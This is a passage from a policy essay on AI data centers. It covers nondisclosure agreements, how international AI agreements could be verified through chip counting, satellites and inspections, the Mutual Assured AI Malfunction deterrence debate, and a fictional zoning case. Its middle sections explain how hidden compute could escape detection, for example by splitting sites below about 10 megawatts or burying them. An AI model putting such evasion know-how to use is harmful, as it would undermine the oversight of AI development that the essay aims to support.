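Laws against these agreements have made slow progress. Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, reported in August that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure. Business groups opposed many of the other bills. That month Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania banned the agreements at agencies he oversees.

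The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026), as introduced, would void nondisclosure agreements and require agencies to disclose them. A bill before the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2026) also covers industrial projects and adds a penalty. In Minnesota, a supporter of a ban said it would leave existing law on trade secrets and non-public information intact, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*. Keeping those protections is the right approach for security, because a council may still need to keep guard plans out of its public files. Where nondisclosure agreements remain legal, a council can insist that each one name the trade secrets it covers, end before the public hearing and exclude information about water, power and taxes.

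### Why AI agreements need visible sites

Governments that agreed to limit or monitor AI development would want to check that the others were keeping their word. Many proposals rely on counting chips, since leading models need thousands of them and few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, break the job into three tasks:

1. Make sure that monitored data centers follow the rules.
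2. Make sure that all new chips go to monitored data centers.
3. Find any existing chips that somebody has hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if dangerous models come to need less compute. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Ownership data helps only partly. The Epoch AI data they cite links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but gives building locations for only 15 percent of them.

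Splitting a data center across several sites makes checking harder only if the sites are small. Suppose a company splits a 1,000-megawatt campus into four sites of 250 megawatts. Satellites can reliably find sites as small as 10 megawatts, so inspectors would just have more places to visit. If the company splits it into 200 sites of 5 megawatts, satellites might miss them all. Burying a data center also hides the building's outline. Heat and power lines would still show that something underground uses a lot of electricity, but it could be a mine or a factory, so inspectors would have to go inside to find out.

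Concentration also makes an agreement easier to enforce because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a building from a single point. But it makes the building a good target. A complete register of sites and chips would be valuable to an attacker too, so the inspecting body would need to keep the detailed entries confidential.

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the first Cold War agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites, overflights, seismographs and spying for verification because the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 therefore banned deliberate concealment that would make verification harder. A similar ban for data centers would conflict with Russia's recent advice to make them harder to see from the air, and a country under attack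 would be unlikely to accept such a ban.

### Inspecting a site without revealing its layout

Inspectors mainly need to know how many chips a site has and what the chips are doing, so they don't need to see most of the building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a proposal to visit only the largest clusters and check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitors on randomly chosen chips or racks. If someone has tampered with 2 percent of the racks, a random check of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Inspectors would need to check nearly the same number of racks on a campus with 5,000 as on one with 50,000. An escort can take the inspectors to each rack by a route that avoids the control rooms.

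Cameras can replace some inspection visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already watches nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that companies show their chips to American export-control officials or accredited auditors in a live video call. But the company controls what a video call shows, so inspectors would still need to visit sometimes.

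A third method is to inspect the data entering and leaving a cluster instead of the rooms that house it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The device records a hash of each piece of data that passes, which is a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor can later choose some of these codes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether it breaks the rules. The auditor learns nothing about the layout, and the operator can't substitute different data without changing the code. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

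Nuclear inspectors have used similarly narrow tools. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the base.

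Ordinary site visits are the most practical option for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use, although they are labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that whistleblower programs and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, while monitoring through chips or attached devices needs much more research. It also warns that careless checking could expose secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that more physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. An agreement signed soon would therefore let inspectors see more of the buildings than one signed after the technical methods mature.

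### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think data centers should stay vulnerable to other states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive. The argument runs as follows:

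1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals can't rely on promises of good behavior, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait.
3. They are able to do so, because the most advanced AI needs huge, visible data centers and a fragile supply of chips.
4. Each government expects this reaction and holds back from a bid for dominance.

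The last step works only while rivals can still disable the data centers, so some vulnerability could make the world more stable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore advises states not to harden AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. The original proposal also favors remote sites, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

Most of a normal security plan is compatible with this. A fence stops an arsonist but not a missile. Vetting staff is less clear-cut because it also hinders foreign saboteurs. Burial, missile defense and secret sites conflict with it most, because they could make a state confident that its project would survive.

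### Objections and replies

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the trigger, with thousands of AI systems developing their successors. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the AI safety research institute MIRI, objects that this trigger leaves very little time to react, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. It suggests earlier, more easily monitored limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers.

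Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably need months or years to produce a superintelligence, and that vague threats can work. They note that nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. The comparison is imperfect because progress in AI research, unlike a blackout, is not obvious to everyone.

A government that can't see a rival's AI projects clearly could perceive a threat where there is none or miss a real one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States seeing chips meant for an ordinary Chinese cloud service and wrongly concluding that China is making a bid for dominance. The United States could also miss a real bid that relied on better algorithms. R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built with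 much less hardware than its American rivals used, surprised American officials in January 2025. Arnold adds that spying on AI projects could raise tensions, since the same spies could steal the technology.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, and that MAIM includes inspections to reduce them. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept the inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it can't detect it until the inspectors are there.

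The best-known critique came from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND in 2025. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats its main points. It argues that the threat isn't believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that if both sides did believe the threat, they would watch each other so anxiously that they could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

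Hendrycks and Khoja see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defense. They want states to start with small acts of sabotage that give a rival time to back down. They are right that the race creates much of the danger, but this doesn't show that open threats would reduce it.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. Some, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question the whole framework. According to MIRI's essay, a developer could restore a saved copy of its model, and in two series of war games sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them. Dispersal would make sabotage even harder. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a delay is still useful, and that a rival that hardened its sites would use resources it needed for research and reveal its intentions.

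Several RAND researchers would rather make AI projects less vulnerable to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects, and that each hide, disperse and harden its own. Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side had weapons that could survive an attack and be used to strike back. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

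Hiding sites would undermine the inspections that any negotiated limit depends on. Spreading computing across several large, declared sites would provide much of the same resilience and still let inspectors count the chips.

### What the strikes of 2026 add

The strikes of 2026 showed that states can disable data centers for months, but none is known to have been an attempt to stop a superintelligence. Iran wanted to put economic pressure on America's partners, use up their air defenses and restore deterrence, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) thinks Iran also hoped to raise doubts about the UAE's plans for AI, but failed. Ukraine said it was retaliating against Russia, which was years behind in AI anyway.

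Ukraine hit at least six data centers in nuclear-armed Russia in October without provoking a nuclear response. This is slight evidence against the worst fears about escalation. But the two countries were already at war, so the strikes are little evidence of how China or the United States would react to an attack in peacetime. The strikes also can't show whether the threat of sabotage would have deterred anyone, because nobody in these wars made that threat to stop a bid for superintelligence.

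Russia's plans to hide and bury its most important data centers may be the most relevant evidence. If the leading AI powers also responded to threats by hiding and burying theirs, MAIM would destroy the visibility it depends on.

### A campus before a zoning vote

Suppose the owner of Alder Ridge, the fictional campus, plans a second one called Mill Fork. It would use 300 megawatts and stand two miles from a town of 8,000 people. The county votes on the zoning in ten weeks. The company's land agent wants to keep the address secret until the vote, its security manager wants to publish as little as possible, and a residents' group has asked for every document.

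Keeping the address secret would protect Mill Fork for ten weeks, or about 1 percent of the 20 years the company expects to run it. Residents who learned of it just before the vote would be angry for much longer. The company therefore publishes the address at once and sorts the other facts like this:

| Fact | Decision |
|---|---|
| Power capacity, water use in a normal year and on the hottest day, noise at the nearest home | Publish, with the name of the engineer who will check the figures |
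| Backup generators | Publish their number, total fuel and test hours; show only the fire service where the tanks and shutoff valves are |
| Site plan | Publish the outlines of the buildings and their distance from homes; let county engineers study the full drawings at the company's office |
| Emergency plan | Publish two pages on fire, smoke and how residents will get warnings; give the full plan to the emergency services |
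| Guards | Say that guards are always on duty, and keep their numbers and routines closed |

The county engineers visit the office because anything they file at the county could become a public record. The security manager objects to publishing the fuel total, but relents when the permit clerk explains that the air-quality application will contain enough detail for anyone to estimate it.

A resident then asks whether the campus will do military work. The company has promised its first tenant confidentiality, and an enemy government might be interested in the answer. But the people living nearby would share the risk of an attack, so they have a strong claim to know before the vote. Without naming the tenant, the company says that no military customer has signed up, and it offers a permit condition requiring it to notify the county before accepting a military customer. The company may lose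 some business as a result.

Two weeks before the vote, an employee notices a drawing on the architect's website that shows the guard room and every camera. The architect removes it the same day. The company assumes somebody has already saved a copy, so it moves the guard room and cameras in the plans, which costs very little because construction hasn't started.
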